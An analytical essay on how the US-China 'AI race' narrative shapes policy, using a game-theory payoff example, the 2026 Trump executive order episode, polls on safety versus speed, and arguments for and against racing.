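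Matt Sheehan called the survival warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence", a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The editors of *Qiushi* would not have printed such a claim by accident, but a commentary under an unfamiliar name carries far less weight than a speech by Xi or a Politburo decision. The essay shows that the leadership will allow people to discuss extinction in an official journal, which should make it safer for Chinese scientists to do so, but it doesn't show that Xi expects an intelligence explosion.

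The warning had not become standard by early December. On 1 December Qiushi's website republished a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, about safe and controllable AI. Zhang quoted Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, and listed "systems going out of control" (系统失控) among the risks, alongside malicious misuse. He connected these risks with public safety and ethics but did not mention human survival.

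## What the race story does to policy and safety

In November 2017, four months after China's State Council published its AI plan, two Cambridge researchers finished a short paper on how people had begun to talk about AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of telling the race story from the risks of an actual race, such as careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the story had some basis in fact, since companies were already competing for a small number of researchers and governments such as China's had announced that they wanted to lead the world.

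The two kinds of risk are connected, because a story about a race can help to bring that race about. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers wrongly believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of British essays about AI. The essayists think the arms-race framing is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

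### How a guess can start a race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build the most powerful AI and holding back to develop it carefully. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the United States first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

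Both countries do best if both hold back. A country that races alone gains a lead but builds less safe AI, so its payoff is 3 and the other country's is 0.

Neither government knows what the other will do. Let *p* be the American estimate of the chance that China races. Holding back gives the United States an average payoff of 4 × (1 − *p*), and racing gives it 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third.

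If American officials put the chance that China races at 20 percent, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If a year of articles about a Chinese sprint to superintelligence then persuades them that the chance is 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race, even though China has done nothing new.

Chinese officials can make the same calculation. Once they see the Americans racing, their own estimate rises above one third and they race too. Both countries get 2 instead of 4. The Americans who predicted that China would race now seem to have been right, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

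Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if the others do.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p*, which is more than the 4 − 4*p* from not racing for every possible value of *p*. Each country should therefore race whether or not the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up with 2 even though they would both prefer the 4 they would get if neither raced. News about China, whether alarming or reassuring, can't cause or prevent this race. To prevent it, the two governments would have to change the payoffs, for example through an agreement with inspections and penalties.

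Critics of the race story mostly assume a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues, for example, think China is not obviously racing now but "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". This warning makes sense only if Chinese leaders would hold back as long as they expected the Americans to do the same.

People who want to race usually assume something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry, explains that if the winner takes nearly everything, a team may improve its chances by relaxing its safety precautions. But believing in a prisoner's dilemma is also a strong reason to want a treaty, since neither country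 can safely stop alone, so the belief doesn't commit anyone to racing.

The race story can also affect how large the prize looks. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is about the payoff, not China's plans. In the example, if the payoff from racing alone were 3.5, holding back would be best only while the chance of China racing was below one fifth. If it were 4, any chance of China racing would make racing the better choice. So a government could judge its rival's intentions correctly and still start a needless race because it overestimated the prize.

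Real governments have intelligence agencies as well as newspapers, and they can change course when they see what the other side does. There is also some evidence that the race story has not been self-fulfilling in China. Chinese outlets quickly translate what American AI executives say, so officials in Beijing have heard years of race talk. Yet their caution about buying Nvidia's H200 chips suggests they have not decided to rush to build AGI. Beijing's push to make its own chips was a response to the export controls, and it would probably have responded the same way however Washington justified them. The example therefore shows how a story could start a race, and Liu and Widder describe a related cycle of spending and controls, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

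### The argument against rules

There is better evidence that people use the race story to oppose regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety rules because speed matters more to its security. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI against other nations. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters said America would lose the arms race to China without it. The ban never became law.

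Abiri finds that the same logic limits regulation in China. The Chinese evidence is harder to interpret, because Beijing also uses regulation to compete. A study Abiri cites argues that Chinese regulators cracked down on internet platforms partly to push large technology companies into fields such as AI and driverless cars. When the Chinese adviser Gao Wen said "development is paramount", he may have been thinking of the United States, but governments also put growth first when they have no rival in mind.

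According to Abiri, the case for sacrificing rules depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

- *A lead will last.* The gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage.
- *Rules slow companies down.* Some companies say that good governance makes development easier, and clear rules about liability reduce uncertainty.
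- *Fewer rules make a country safer.* Without them, attackers can more easily use AI for hacking and disinformation now, for biological weapons later, and eventually companies may release systems that nobody can control.

The last of these objections is the strongest, because it applies even if deregulation produces a lead. The first is less decisive than it looks, because a narrow gap in test scores can still mean months of work, as the usual six-month estimate suggests. The claim that rules help companies relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, and Abiri credits emission standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. But a car company can design a cleaner engine to meet a known limit, while AI companies don't yet have an equally clear test for whether a model is safe, so AI rules could cost more and achieve less.

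### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest recent case began on 21 May 2026, when Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an AI executive order hours before it was due to start. The order would have invited companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Officials were worried about hacking, and in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in Wall Street bank chiefs to warn them about Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

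When Trump called off the signing of an executive order to rein in AI, he said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). There may have been other reasons. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) called the cause "not entirely clear" and reported that several chief executives could not attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight lobbying campaign by technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared product delays and trouble sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

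Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett identifies is that the government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out any compulsory licence. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the AI industry's "latest victory". *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) emphasised how far Trump had moved towards oversight. Both descriptions are fair, because Politico was comparing the order with the May draft and Cameron was comparing it with Trump's earlier policy.

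Trump gave the race with China as his reason, but we can only infer that the race caused the delay and, with less confidence, that it caused the shorter review. A company can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one, so a 90-day review would mostly have delayed sales, not research. That fits the companies' worries about product schedules better than it fits a worry about losing to China. Still, lobbyists who care about schedules may have persuaded him by talking about China, and the public record doesn't show what they told him.

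In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that winning would itself help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). About two weeks later, he and the leaders of AI companies signed an agreement that included internal and external reviews of the companies' technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). So the race story has not stopped his administration from adopting safety measures. These measures rely heavily on the companies' cooperation. That may be because of the race, but Trump had also promised to undo Biden's AI rules and has long disliked regulation.

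### What Americans say about the trade-off

Americans mostly don't choose speed over safety when a pollster mentions China, which suggests that the race story hasn't persuaded most of them. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey that asked about speed and safety in general. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, grew out of Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI, so it had no obvious interest in finding that Americans prefer caution. A Fox News poll described by Balara (2025) mentioned "countries like China". *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports a survey by the polling company Change Research that explicitly raised the possibility of falling behind China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll about slowing down.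 America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, asked voters to consider the threat of Chinese leadership in AI before they answered.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety rules and develop AI more slowly, or reduce rules and go as fast as possible | 80 percent to 9 percent |
| Fox News (Balara) | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent to 20 percent |
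| Change Research (Swartz) | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico (Goddard) | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind | Split |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit AI development, or develop it as quickly as possible | 50 percent to 33 percent |

Support for caution seems to weaken when poll questions describe falling behind more vividly. Respondents in the Politico poll were split even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But the polls differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. For example, "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slow down".

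The last poll in the table comes closest to testing the race story, because the same people answered twice. Before they considered the Chinese threat, 19 percent wanted the fastest possible development, and afterwards 33 percent did. This suggests that the story can change minds, though half of the voters still wanted limits. The poll was not a proper experiment, however, because people who have just answered questions about a threat can guess what the pollster is interested in, and no second group answered twice without hearing about China. In a better test, a randomly chosen half of the sample would get the race story and the other half a neutral account, and both would answer the question again a few weeks later to show whether any difference had lasted.

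Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership. Swartz notes that an earlier Change Research survey found majority support for keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports similar support for American leadership. When pollsters ask people to rate several goals separately, competing with China ranks lower. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

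Americans also tend to be wrong about who is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in late June, before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Three times as many named China as named the United States as more advanced in developing AI, though many were unsure. The best models at the time were American. News stories that present China as winning may have contributed to this mistake, but so may Chinese phones, electric cars and high-speed trains.

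### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The simplest is that it might lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. This is a good argument against provoking a rival who would otherwise hold back. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks China will race anyway, because American restraint would then make an American defeat more likely.

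Another danger is war. If one government thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack while it still can, perhaps by striking data centres. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the researchers think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

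The worst danger, in their view, is that people lose control of the technology altogether. They write that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race leaves less time to work out how to make advanced AI do what people intend, and it gives each country a reason to keep its research secret. It also worsens what they call the "unilateralist's curse," in which several developers decide separately whether a system is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40 percent.

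Some promoters of the race share this fear. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang had urged Washington to compete harder with China.

In the payoff example, this danger lowers the value of racing, and of holding back while the other country races, because an uncontrolled AI system would endanger both countries. It is uncertain how much of the danger comes from rivalry between the two. American companies also race each other and would still have reasons to hurry if nobody mentioned China.

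Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even with a rival. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Sharing safety research could work in a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt, provided that the research doesn't also help the rival build more powerful models.

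### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is also about safety. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. The leader could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal of September 2026 also relied on using a lead this way.

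Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which supports their view. If being ahead is always a reason to stay ahead, no government will use its lead for safety. Supporters of racing could answer that Trump eventually signed the June order and the September agreement, and that a country with no lead would find even those measures harder to accept.

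*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, includes opposing views on whether the greatest risk lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability. If the danger is that neither government knows who is close to a breakthrough, a shorter period of uncertainty gives them less time to miscalculate. Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument is more persuasive about war than about loss of control over AI, because a faster race would give safety researchers less of the time they need.

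A race can also mobilise money and political will. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans into founding NASA and paying for more science teaching, and much of that was useful whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* makes an economic case for racing, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Fear of China could also persuade Congress to pay for stronger defences against hackers. AI companies may not need the encouragement, since they already had commercial reasons to plan hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year.

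Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear is reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States. If the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate other countries, it could be disastrous for the United States to hold back alone, even if that reduced the risk of an accident.

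This argument supports being able to race more clearly than it supports racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, China gets 5 for racing alone only if the United States fails to respond. If the Americans could quickly catch up, China would get closer to 2, less than the 4 it would get if both held back. American chips, researchers and data centres could therefore deter China from racing. But for deterrence to work, Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would hold back if they did. They have less reason to believe this when the American government says it is racing for "global dominance".
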